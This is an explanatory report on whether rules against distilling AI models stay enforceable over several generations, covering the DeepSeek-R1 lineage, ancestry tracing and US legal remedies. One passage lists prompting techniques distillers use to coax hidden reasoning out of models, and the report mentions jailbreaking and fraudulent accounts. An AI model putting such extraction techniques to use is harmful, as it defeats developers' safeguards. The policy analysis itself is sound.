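# Can rules on AI model distillation be enforced after repeated distillation?

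## What is distillation, and how does knowledge pass through a chain of models?

Distillation is training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student gains some of the teacher's abilities. Companies often train a very large language model and then distil it into smaller ones that cost less to run. Disputes arise when the teacher belongs to someone else. American AI companies accuse Chinese competitors of collecting training data from their models in bulk, in some cases through fraudulent accounts. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) recounts that the White House issued a memorandum in April 2026 warning of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". Companies and governments want rules against such distillation. Critics answer that a student can become a teacher itself, and that the rules will be unenforceable after a few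 rounds of distillation in a few countries. Whether they are right depends partly on what passes from teacher to student, and how.

### From prompts to a trained student

Usually, a developer picks a set of prompts, collects the teacher's answers, throws out the bad ones, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small, targeted set of examples.

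The Chinese company DeepSeek documented these steps for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, took prompts from mathematics, coding, science and logic, sampled several answers to each, and kept only the correct ones. They checked some answers with fixed rules and had another DeepSeek model, V3, compare others with known solutions. They also dropped reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples, to which they added about 200,000 samples on writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks.

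The samples average about 5,400 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), for a total of about 4.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Distillation of this kind therefore adds a relatively small amount of training to a model that somebody has already trained, at great expense, on ordinary text.

In the last step, the training software goes through the teacher's answers token by token and adjusts the student's parameters to make the student more likely to produce each next token. This can work with very little data. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small students on about 1,000 answers each. One student with 3 billion parameters, trained on answers from OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, improved from 39.8% to 53.4% on a standard set of maths problems. But only 19 of the 24 students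 they trained improved on both of the maths tests used.

### What the student trains on

Distillation originally meant training a student model on a teacher model's full probabilities, not just its answers. At every position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. Suppose the teacher gives 70% to "therefore", 20% to "so", and spreads the remaining 10% over everything else. A student that trains only on the teacher's text gets the word that was picked but none of these probabilities.

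Let T(v) be the teacher's probability for a token v, and S(v) the student's. Training on text minimises −log S(y), where y is the token the teacher produced. Training on full probabilities minimises −Σ T(v) log S(v), summed over the whole vocabulary, which is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. If the software draws y at random according to T, the average of −log S(y) equals this sum. Text is therefore a noisy sample of the same information, and a distiller who cannot see the probabilities can partly compensate by collecting more text.

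Written reasoning is also text, but it is much longer than the final answer and shows the steps leading to it. On one set of prompts, Rawat and colleagues found that R1's full responses averaged 5,086 words, while the final answers alone averaged 284.

A teacher can also grade answers that the student writes itself. The teacher scores or ranks them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) shifts the student towards the kind of answer that scored well. A student can learn this way without training on any text the teacher wrote. The research institute Ai2 used Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as a judge in training its Olmo 3 models. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) found from the training scripts that the judge scored responses to prompts with no checkable answer, where a grader's preferences matter most.

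How much of this a distiller can get depends on how the developer offers the model. The developer can keep the model on its own servers and let software send it requests through a paid interface, called an API, or release it as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and train further.

| Teaching signal | Through a typical API | With open weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
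| Full probabilities | No; at most the likeliest few tokens | Yes |
| Text of the answers | Yes | Yes |
| Written reasoning | Usually a summary, or nothing | Yes, if the model writes any |
| Judgements of the student's answers | Yes | Yes |

Only the reasoning row is contested. Companies usually hide their models' full reasoning from users. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, a frontier AI safety body, lists ways distillers try to extract it. They prompt for step-by-step working on hard science problems, ask the model to critique and improve a draft chain of reasoning, or have it grade an answer and explain in full how it did so. It is unclear how often this succeeds. Sokhansanj finds no evidence that distillers have obtained full hidden reasoning or token-level probabilities, but only the companies hold the logs that could show whether they have.

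The table describes what an interface returns, not what the customer may do with it. Terms of service often forbid using the answers to train a competing model.

### The line from DeepSeek-R1

A chain forms when a student model becomes the teacher of another model. The original teacher's direct students are generation one, the models they teach are generation two, and so on.

R1 is a convenient starting point because its developer, DeepSeek, invited people to distil it. DeepSeek released the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and announced that customers could use API outputs for fine-tuning and distillation. In the same notice, it introduced six smaller models that it had distilled itself. These began as open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on the 800,000 samples described above. The reasoning samples came from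 a checkpoint partway through R1's training, so the six models learned from an unfinished version of R1. DeepSeek then used the same samples to finish training R1.

The model s1.1-32B came from outside the company. Its makers, who publish as simplescaling on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, had already trained an earlier model, s1-32B, on 1,000 questions with reasoning generated by Google's Gemini. For s1.1 they replaced Gemini's reasoning with R1's. The score on the first 2025 paper of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 26.7% to 60.0%, while the score on the 2024 problems stayed at 56.7%. The 2025 gain was only five more correct answers, because an AIME paper has 15 questions.

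The comparison with DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter student is more telling, since that model had 800 times as many examples:

| Test | s1.1-32B (1,000 examples) | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (800,000 examples) | R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2025, first paper | 60.0 | 46.1 | 65.0 |
| MATH500 | 95.4 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 63.6 | 62.1 | 71.5 |

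The s1.1 scores benefited from software that made the model keep reasoning, up to four times, when it was about to stop. Two of s1.1's three wins are also narrow. Still, an outside group's model roughly matched the official student after training on a thousand R1 answers, which fit in one small file.

All seven of these models are generation one. Nemotron-3-Super, from the American chip company Nvidia, is a documented example of generation two. Adhikesaven and colleagues traced its ancestry with ModSleuth, a system they built that reads papers, model descriptions and code and records every upstream model and dataset that developers have declared. They found that Nvidia trained the model on a maths dataset called Nemotron-PrismMath. The dataset's description names three models that generated its problems and solutions, including R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was itself distilled from R1. This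 doesn't establish how much of R1 passed to Nemotron-3-Super by that route. The model has 465 recorded ancestors, counting both models and datasets.

Claims that R1 was itself distilled from other models are allegations. Rawat and colleagues cite a February 2026 Reuters report on an OpenAI memo, which alleges that DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling American models. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper admits only that the base model trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained large numbers of answers generated by OpenAI models. The team denies intentionally including OpenAI's synthetic data in the final phase of that training. On this account, knowledge from OpenAI's models may have reached R1 through the open web without anyone at DeepSeek prompting them.

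Rawat and colleagues also tested R1 against a list of possible teachers. OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top, but they call the result preliminary. The evidence is weak because their method needs an earlier model from the same family for comparison, and the one they used for R1, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, is far smaller. o1 also doesn't reveal its full reasoning, which is where their method finds most of its signal. If the allegation is true, each model's generation number rises by one, so R1 becomes generation one of an American teacher and Nemotron-3-Super, an American model, becomes generation three.

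### Where "distilled from" loses its edge

In most of these cases, a student model trained directly on a teacher model's answers. Much real model-building is less direct. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the Olmo models at Ai2, gives an example in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* (May 2026). A developer pays for access to a GPT model and uses its outputs to train a small tool like olmOCR, which turns PDFs into clean text. The tool then produces a large amount of new data, which is used to train a third model, often one built from scratch. Lambert asks whether this final model counts as a distillation of GPT, but he does not answer the question.

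There is a decent case that the final model is not distilled from GPT. Its training data need not contain a sentence that GPT wrote. Most of the text comes from whoever wrote the PDFs, and GPT supplied skill at transcription, which the final model may never acquire. The case on the other side is that without GPT, the transcription tool would have been worse or more expensive to make, and the final model would have had less to learn from.

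Under the definition used by Adhikesaven and colleagues, GPT is a direct ancestor of Lambert's third model. They count as a direct dependency anything upstream that affects a model's training or weights, including text-recognition systems and filters, and everything those depended on in turn. They call an artifact indirect if it only guided the developers' decisions, such as a model used for evaluation. A rule that covered only models trained on GPT's own outputs would apply to the tool but not to the third model.

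The broad definition suits an audit, where the aim is to miss nothing, but as a legal test it would cover almost everybody. Adhikesaven and colleagues verified 1,654 dependencies across four model releases. In 350 of them, the upstream item was used to generate, filter or otherwise process training data, and in only 28, a model started from another model's weights. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 shows how indirect a dependency can be. A small classifier trained on a Llama model's ratings selected maths web pages for SmolLM3's training data. Llama therefore influenced which pages SmolLM3 trained on, although it wrote none of them.

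The longest paths had eight hops, but a hop can be a dataset or a filter, so these paths may include fewer than eight generations of distillation. The counts are minimums because ModSleuth uses only information that developers publish. The developers themselves were unaware of some of the links.

The largest companies also use distillation. At the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether his company xAI had ever distilled technology from OpenAI. Musk replied, "Generally AI companies distill other AI companies." Asked whether that was a yes, he said, "Partly." Musk had an incentive to make the practice sound normal and gave no amounts or methods, so his testimony is stronger evidence about xAI than about the rest of the industry. Lambert offers better evidence for the general claim in Interconnects, where he writes that Ai2 distilled Olmo from a mix of open and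 closed models, and that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distillations of Chinese open-weight ones.

### Where a rule could apply

A rule could apply at four points. It could govern access to the teacher by limiting who may hold an account, how much they may query it, and what the API returns. It could govern training by forbidding the use of certain outputs as data, though developers train on their own machines, where outsiders see little. It could govern release, when a developer publishes a model's weights or opens an API to it, or deployment, when a business or public body runs the model in a product or service. Rules on access and training have to be enforced against the distiller, while rules on release and deployment can be enforced once the model exists. But if those later rules depend on the model's ancestry, someone still has to prove it using documents, watermarks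 hidden in the teacher's text, or the model's behaviour.

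## Why might rules on distillation be futile once it has been repeated?

Difficulty in proving a model's ancestry is only one of the problems critics raise. In its strongest form, their argument has six premises:

1. Anyone who can read a model's outputs can turn them into training data.
2. Nobody can recall published weights.
3. Legal duties bind the first copier, but not people who learn from the copy.
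4. Traces of the original teacher fade, or mix with traces of other models, as distillation repeats.
5. Some link in a long chain will lie in a country that permits it.
6. So many developers distil that strict enforcement would hit innocent ones.

The argument is that rules against distillation cannot work after a few rounds of it. None of the writers below defends the whole argument, but most supply one or two of its premises. Several want more enforcement, which makes their concessions more persuasive.

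### Copies that nobody can stop or recall

Ryan Fedasiuk (2026), a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that a ban on distillation is "not technically enforceable". He reasons that anyone with access to a model's outputs, including an honest customer, can rearrange them into training data. He links the phrase to an article by Sokhansanj, but Sokhansanj doesn't make that claim and argues for policing fraudulent access.

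DSHR's Blog (2026) argues more broadly that every answer reveals part of the model, so enough queries could in principle replicate it. But the results of s1.1-32B, the student trained on a thousand R1 answers, showed that distillers don't need a replica.

Distillers also don't have to collect the outputs themselves. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Tom Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that gives people in China access to American models. Its resellers, called transfer stations, pass on requests from professors, students and programmers while hiding their origin. Some also sell the logs to Chinese model makers. The questions in those logs are ordinary, so a developer looking for suspicious prompts may find nothing odd. Uren thinks the US government's brief export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models probably would have prevented Chinese distillation, but only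 because they kept practically everyone from using the models.

Once a developer publishes weights, every download is a complete working copy on somebody else's machine. Fedasiuk accepts that open weights "cannot be unreleased", and nobody in this debate disputes it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *how to catch a distilled model* extends the point to closed models, arguing that distillation is so easy, and so hard to stop, that selling tokens through an API barely differs from selling weights, "other than a four month lag". The comment offers no evidence for the figure, and a distilled model does not have the same weights as its teacher. But if the comment is roughly right, keeping a model on private servers only delays its spread.

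### Copiers beyond the reach of the law

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) gives the most careful defence of the legal premise. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. A customer who opens an API account accepts the developer's terms, but a competitor who gets the same outputs elsewhere, such as in a public dataset, does not. Such datasets are easy to find, because researchers post collections of scraped outputs and paid data annotators submit model-written answers without disclosing it. Copyright would bind the competitor too, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that AI companies own any copyright in what their models write.

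This argument is about American private law and does not rule out state action. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures separate good uses of AI from bad ones by statute than leave that to companies' terms.

However, a statute can be enforced only within the country that passed it. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert predicts that Chinese companies would probably keep abusing American APIs even if the United States banned it, since Chinese makers of multimedia models already use copyrighted material in ways that no American company would risk. Fedasiuk points out that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in an American court to settle claims over pirated books, whereas there is no forum where the Chinese company Moonshot would pay for copying Anthropic. He also expects determined developers to route their work through API resellers or data-labelling firms in third countries.

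Some of that infrastructure is already in place. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by CNAS, a Washington think tank that favours enforcement, used internet-wide scans to look for the software that transfer stations run on, and found it disproportionately often in Hong Kong and Singapore.

Some governments encourage distillation rather than just tolerating it. In *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, Charles Sun (2026) describes Chinese cities competing to subsidise computing for AI firms. He argues that this rewards firms for gaining capability from any available source, including distillation.

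One permissive country is not enough to exempt a whole chain of distilled models, though. Suppose a developer in such a country distils an American model and a company in Germany distils the result. German law determines whether the German company has done anything wrong, and a legislature could write that law to cover models with a forbidden ancestor. The permissive country's law protects later developers elsewhere only if legal duties end with the first copier.

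### Ancestry that nobody can untangle

Lambert says that multi-stage processes "muddle the exact impact" of the original model. This concerns how much that teacher model contributed, not whether a test could detect its contribution. A faint trace might still identify the teacher even if its contribution was small.

Even after one round of distillation, an investigator cannot identify the teacher model from the student's strengths alone. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and coding tests than on abstract puzzles. That pattern would fit distillation, but it would fit equally well if Chinese developers had put their limited resources into commercially useful skills. Identifying the teacher gets harder in later generations, because each developer adds data from elsewhere and can paraphrase a teacher's answers before using them.

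The worry about innocent developers comes partly from the uncertainty of the tests. Some of the developers they implicate will have done nothing, and others will have built on a model without knowing its history. Adhikesaven and colleagues found dependencies that developers had missed. Lambert says that most startups and research groups smaller than xAI have very likely distilled from Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent, so a strict rule would catch ordinary practice along with the industrial campaigns. Sokhansanj and the Center for Data Innovation also warn of damage to legitimate developers, though both take the campaigns seriously.

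### The arithmetic of proof and branching

Repeated distillation makes enforcement harder because each round adds a link that investigators must prove and increases the number of models they must trace. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators have a 0.8 probability of proving that a given student model trained on a given teacher's outputs. If the links are independent, the chance of proving a chain of n links is 0.8 to the power n, or about 33% for five links. If every model teaches ten others, a single original model leads to 100,000 models in the fifth round alone.

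| Generation | Chance of proving the whole chain | Models in that generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 100,000 |

Assuming a probability of 0.8 per link is not especially pessimistic. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* lists what a company may have to prove to enforce its terms: who acted, under which account, with what intent, and with what measurable harm. If the company has a 0.95 chance of proving each of these, and the chances are independent, its chance of proving all four for one link is about 0.81. Fedasiuk notes that even for the first link, the evidence so far has come from the accusing companies' own forensics.

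Independence is a strong assumption, however, because one leaked training log, or one developer who documents everything, could settle several links at once. If the same 80% of cases were provable at every link, the chance of proving the whole chain would stay at 0.8 however long it became. If each link instead failed in a different fifth of cases, nobody could ever prove a five-link chain. A 0.8 chance of proving each link is therefore compatible with any chance from 0 to 0.8 of proving all five.

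Investigators might also be able to skip the intermediate models, because a watermark that survived every round of training would connect the last model directly to the first teacher.

Some penalties also require less proof than a court would. The US government can put a foreign company on the Entity List, after which exports to it need a licence. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of being involved in them. If a lower standard raised the chance of proving each link in a chain of distillation from 0.8 to 0.95, the chance of proving all the links in a five-link chain would rise from 0.33 to 0.77. A lower standard also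 catches more companies that did nothing wrong. But the article proposes listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which Anthropic accuses of querying its models directly, so the government would have only one link to establish for each company.

CNAS concedes that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can freely distil from that developer's models. With ten students per model, three generations produce 1,110 descendants. The share that investigators could prove shrinks with each generation, but the expected number of provable descendants grows, from 8 of 10 in the first generation to 64 of 100 in the second and 512 of 1,000 in the third. Investigators would therefore run out of staff before they ran out of cases they could win.

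Branching also makes early action worth more. Stopping one of the ten first-generation models before it teaches any others removes that model and the 110 descendants it would have had by generation three, while stopping a third-generation model removes only that model. However, the missing model's students might learn from one of the other nine instead, which is more likely if the teachers are alike. Assuming ten students per model hides differences between teachers, since a few popular models have many students and plenty have none.

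### From "untraceable" to "futile"

All this firmly supports the conclusion that no government will trace every descendant of a widely distilled model. But that makes rules futile only if they were meant to stop every descendant, and few advocates of enforcement claim that they are. Fedasiuk wants sanctions on companies that extract outputs through large-scale fraud, and says that stopping them would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. CNAS wants better detection and higher costs for the companies and resellers involved. Just Security proposes pressing the companies to change their conduct, with clear conditions for easing the pressure if they do. Even the LessWrong post, which proposes a hidden signature for identifying distilled models, says the signature can support attribution and accountability but cannot stop distillation.

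The most modest of these aims is to delay distillers. The commenter who saw little difference between tokens and weights still allowed for a four-month lag, and those months are worth a great deal to a company selling the best available model. A rule that stretched the lag to eight months would double the company's lead, even if every premise of the futility argument is true. The gain would recur with each new frontier model if distillers need fresh access each time.

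Rules can still raise the cost of distillation when proof is weak, provided the penalties are heavy and someone can collect them. If a distiller stands to gain $10 million and has a 0.33 chance of being found out, a penalty of a little over $30 million cancels the expected gain. But if Moonshot will never pay, certain proof would deter it no better than a guess, so the lack of a forum weakens deterrence more than the length of the chain does. This is why Fedasiuk turns to sanctions, which can cut a company off from American cloud services, capital and Western business customers without anyone having to collect a penalty. He would also put distillation middlemen on the Entity List to push offenders towards slower, smaller and more expensive channels.

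Enforcement already adds to the grey market's costs. CNAS reports that CloseAI, a large transfer station, lists a "ban cost" among its operating expenses. That cost can't be crippling, since Uren reports that Chinese users pay as much as 70% to 90% less than the official price for Claude. Part of that discount is illusory, because some sellers split one subscription among several customers, and some charge for a frontier model but send the requests to a cheaper one. A distiller who buys from the second kind of seller may be training on the wrong model's outputs.

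A government can also try to keep models out of particular markets, for example by barring a named developer's models from public procurement or forbidding American cloud companies to host them. The weights would still circulate elsewhere. Such a rule need not depend on a model's ancestry, but it could fail to cover a descendant that another company releases under a new name.

Critics can still argue that the rules are futile because the delay and extra cost would be too small to matter. Uren comes close to this view. He expects the grey market to adjust to any restriction short of an outright ban, and doubts that Washington has the leverage or the will to do more. He notes that, to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, the administration dropped a reported plan to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List. Just Security, which argues for sanctions, reports that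 when Anthropic banned fraudulent accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. Sun adds that closing one route shifts demand to others, such as open models and licensed technology. But he doesn't think the rules are futile, because export controls and prosecutions have raised Chinese costs and slowed some transfers of capability.

This argument is better than the one from untraceable chains, but different. It depends on how many months a given rule delays distillers and how much money it costs them, which can't be calculated by multiplying probabilities along a chain.

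### What would refute each premise

Four of the premises are mainly empirical. The premise that nobody can recall weights is also factual, but it is so close to certain that it is more useful to ask how quickly old weights lose their value. The premise about legal duties is about current law, so a legislature can make it false by changing the law.

| Premise | Kind of claim | What would refute it |
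| --- | --- | --- |
| Readable outputs become training data | Empirical, as to how much ability passes | Students trained on all the outputs a distiller could realistically collect fail to gain the abilities that matter |
| Nobody can recall published weights | Factual, close to certain | A developer withdraws a popular model and working copies become hard to find |
| Duties bind only the first copier | Legal, and different in each country | A statute or ruling holds a later developer liable for learning from the copy |
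| Traces fade or mix | Empirical | A test identifies the original teacher several generations on, despite paraphrasing and mixed data, and rarely flags unrelated models |
| Some link lies in a permissive country | Empirical and political | Every country with the computing power to train a useful link enforces similar rules |
| Strict enforcement hits the innocent | Empirical, but dependent on how officials draft the rule | A strictly enforced rule stops deliberate offenders and burdens few others |

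Three of the argument's premises can each block enforcement alone, so refuting one of them would not defeat the argument. A perfect ancestry test does not help against a developer who broke no law. A law that binds every later generation cannot be enforced if nobody can show which models it covers. Neither the test nor the law helps against a company whose own government protects it and which needs nothing from abroad. Anyone defending a rule based on ancestry therefore has to answer all three objections for the same developer.

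## Do legal duties reach the second and later generations?

American law gives a company several possible claims against the first developer that copies its model, though none is certain to succeed. It offers far less against later developers, and any claim against them depends mostly on what they knew. A hypothetical chain of three companies shows where each duty stops.

Company A, an American firm, keeps its model on its own servers, and its terms of service forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs. B, a company in Shenzhen, opens several hundred accounts under false names, collects a million answers and trains a student model on them. B then publishes the student's weights under the MIT licence. C, a start-up in Ohio that has never had an account with A, downloads the weights, has B's model answer a new set of prompts, and trains its own student on those answers.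 B's model is generation one and C's is generation two.

The MIT licence lets C do almost anything with B's model, but B can license only the rights it holds. If A has some right over what B's model learned, B's licence does not remove it. Under the licence, B also gives no warranty that the model is free of infringement, so C probably could not make B pay if A sued C and won.

Lee writes in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* that the legal stakes depend on how the distiller got access to the teacher and on which contracts or statutes limited that access. This favours C, whose only access was to B's model, with B's permission. The answers below cover American law. European law puts duties on those who place a model on the market, and a Chinese court would apply its own law to B.

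### A contract that C never signed

A's most obvious claim is for breach of contract, because B accepted A's terms and broke them, but even that claim is uncertain. Henderson and Lemley found in 2025 that model developers had enforced such terms only by suspending accounts, and that none had yet sought damages or an injunction. They suspect that developers hold back because courts might not enforce the terms, and they expect clauses against competitors, such as A's ban on training competing models, to be harder to enforce than clauses against harmful uses.

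Copyright preemption is one obstacle. Federal copyright law displaces state-law claims, including contract claims, that are equivalent to copyright claims. A's terms restrict what customers may do with text in which A probably has no copyright. A court could conclude that A is using a contract to obtain a right that Congress chose not to grant.

Federal appeals courts disagree about this, and the Chicago court's precedent is more favourable to A than New York's. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the court in Chicago enforced a licence against a customer who bought a telephone directory on disc and resold the listings online, even though it assumed nobody held copyright in them. In 2022, the court in New York rejected a contract claim against Google by the lyrics website Genius, whose terms barred visitors from copying its transcriptions.

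However, the reasoning in *ProCD* does not help A against C. The court held that a contract differs from copyright because it binds only its parties, while "strangers may do as they please". It added that the licence would not bind someone who found the disc in the street. A's best answer to preemption therefore requires A to concede that its terms do not bind strangers such as C. If A argues instead that its terms follow the outputs wherever they go, those terms look more like copyright, which weakens A's claim against B.

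A could also accuse C of interfering with A's contract with B. This claim would require C to have known about the contract and induced B to break it, for instance by paying B to distil A's model. In this chain, B had already broken the contract before C became involved.

### Copyright would bind C, if A had any

Copyright does bind people who have signed no contract. A publisher can sue someone who copies its novel, and an honest belief that the copying was lawful is no defence. If A owned copyright in whatever passed from its model to B's and then to C's, C would face a serious risk of liability.

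Sokhansanj argues that A has no such copyright. An AI system cannot be an author, so copyright covers an output only if a person contributed enough to it. A owns the copyright in its software, but distillers never get the code. Henderson and Lemley add that several developers assign any rights in the outputs to the customer. Under those terms, any copyright in the million answers would belong to B, even though B lied to get them.

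Even if a court disagrees about the outputs, A's position does not improve much. Copyright protects particular wording, and C trained on sentences that B's model generated, so A would have to show that its own wording survived in them. Copyright does not cover skill at solving equations, which is probably what C wanted.

Henderson and Lemley think courts could treat a model's weights as purely functional, like the settings of a machine, and refuse them copyright. Even if A's weights were protected, B did not copy them. And if B has no copyright in its own weights, the MIT licence permitted C to do something that B could not have forbidden under copyright.

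### Licences that claim the student's students

That doubt also weakens open-weight licences that try to bind later generations. BigScience, the research collaboration that built BLOOM, wrote such a licence in 2022. It defines derivatives to include any model trained on BLOOM's outputs so that it performs similarly, and its restrictions on harmful uses apply to derivatives too. Google put a similar definition in the terms of its early Gemma models and required distributors to pass the restrictions on. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires less of anyone who trains a model on Llama's outputs and distributes it. They must put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name.

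Suppose B had distilled Gemma instead of A's model and published the student model without passing on the restrictions. Google could accuse B of breaking the licence, but C would again not have agreed to any terms.

Free-software licences such as the GPL avoid this problem because copyright protects the program. Nobody may copy it without permission, and only the licence gives permission, so even someone who never agreed to the licence infringes copyright by copying the program in breach of its conditions. A licence on model weights works the same way only if copyright protects the weights. Otherwise the licence is an ordinary contract, and if one developer fails to pass it on, it doesn't bind anyone later in the chain.

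Even if copyright protects Gemma's weights, it would not necessarily cover models distilled from Gemma. A student trained on Gemma's answers contains none of those weights. The developer who ran Gemma to get the answers would have needed Google's permission, but a later developer who finds the answers in a public dataset has copied only text.

### What C knew

Under trade secret law, a later user's liability depends partly on what they knew. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act makes it unlawful to acquire a secret that one knows, or has reason to know, was obtained by improper means. It also covers using a secret that one knows or has reason to know, at the time of use, came from or through someone who obtained it improperly. The definition is not limited to the first recipient. If C distilled B's model knowing that B had improperly obtained A's secrets, A could sue C, as well as the developer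 of any later student model who also knew.

A must first show that B took a secret, which Sokhansanj thinks A would fail to do. Trade secret law protects information that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret, but A sells its model's answers to anyone with an account. A's best reply is that B learned far more from a million answers than an ordinary customer could.

The case closest to that argument is *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife offered free life insurance quotes online from its own database. Its competitors hired someone to collect more than 43 million of them with an automated program. In 2020, the federal appeals court in Atlanta held that this could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single quote. Compulife had let the public request as many quotes as people could manage by hand, but it had not let anyone use a robot to take a large part of the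 database.

Sokhansanj treats *Compulife* as the outer limit of trade secret law and doubts that it covers distillation, since the case concerned a proprietary database and alleged copying of code. The quotes in *Compulife* were entries in the secret database, so collecting enough of them reproduced part of the secret, but A's model has no stored table of answers for B to rebuild. The decision still helps A show that B used improper means, because the statute counts misrepresentation as improper and B lied about who it was. But A lacks a convincing account of which secret B obtained by lying. A would have one if B had obtained full hidden reasoning or token-level probabilities. Sokhansanj mentions one recent lawsuit that alleged trade secret theft through jailbreaking, which means using prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. The case settled before any ruling on the merits.

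*Compulife* also bears on C, because the defendants had someone else collect the quotes, and a developer cannot escape liability that way. C is in a better position than those defendants because it did not hire B and, as far as the example goes, did not know about the false accounts. If A wrote to C with the evidence, C would have reason to know, and A could argue that each further use of B's model is unlawful. It is harder to say whether C also uses A's secret by merely running its own finished student model, and a court might let C continue in return for a royalty.

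C's strongest defence is that B published the weights, because information that everybody has is no longer a secret. A California appeals court faced a similar problem in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004). The film and electronics industries accused Andrew Bunner of reposting a program for unscrambling DVDs, which somebody had allegedly written by breaking a software licence. The court refused an injunction because the program had already spread so widely that the secret was probably lost. A could answer that nobody can read its methods in B's weights, which are long lists of numbers. But C would probably win this point, because anyone can download the model and question it, as C did, and the federal statute treats reverse engineering as a proper means of discovery.

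Congress could weaken that defence by defining distillation itself as trade secret theft. Sokhansanj reports interest in bringing it under statutes such as the Economic Espionage Act, which makes such theft a crime. He opposes this, partly because the definition could spread from government cases to private lawsuits. Under the rule on knowledge, if distillation were theft, every developer who knowingly built on a distilled model could also become a defendant. Once officials had publicly accused the maker of a popular open-weight model, few of its users could claim they didn't know about the alleged distillation.

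### Breaking in, and using what somebody else took

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, penalises people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. B's false accounts make a CFAA claim more promising than a copyright or trade secret claim, though the Supreme Court narrowed the statute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

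Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use, but not for that purpose. The Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because the statute covers which parts of a computer a person may enter, not why they enter them. By the same logic, a customer with a legitimate account who trains a competing model on A's answers has broken A's terms but has generally committed no federal computer crime.

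B is in a worse position. Sokhansanj thinks that using false accounts, misrepresenting credentials and trying to return after a ban could all violate the CFAA. He cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. A prosecutor would have the easiest case if A had closed B's accounts and B had come back under new names.

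A civil claim might bring in little money, though. The Court noted in *Van Buren* that the statute's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harm, such as corrupted files. A could try to recover what it spent investigating the accounts, but those definitions probably don't cover the loss of its lead over B.

C never accessed A's computers. The CFAA has no general rule against using information that someone else obtained by hacking, so A would need evidence that C conspired with B. The same gap exists for some generation-one models, because a developer who buys a reseller's logs can train directly on A's outputs without agreeing to A's terms or accessing A's systems.

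### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to delete models that they built on wrongly obtained data. Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned it on, but it was on by default for most users. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC required Everalbum to delete the face data and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. In a 2022 settlement, the FTC required the diet company WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete algorithms built on data from children.

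These orders treat the trained model as a product of the wrongdoing. Deleting only the data would have let Everalbum keep the models trained on it. The same remedy applied to B would cover the million answers and the student trained on them.

Only the FTC can enforce its statute, so A cannot ask a court for this remedy under it. Another difference is that Everalbum and WW were accused of mistreating consumers, while the victim in this chain is a rival AI company. The FTC would have to argue that lying to a supplier in order to copy its product is unfair or deceptive, and then make a company in Shenzhen comply.

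Even a complete win against B would not affect C's model, because an order against B binds only B and those acting with it, and C already has its own copy of the weights. The FTC would need a separate case based on C's own conduct. It might have one if C advertised its model as free of distilled data while knowing where B's abilities came from.

### What the White House and Congress have added

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent a memorandum, NSTM-4, to the heads of executive departments on 23 April 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), the memorandum describes campaigns by foreign entities, mainly in China, that combine proxy accounts with jailbreaking. Defense One (2026) reported that it names no companies.

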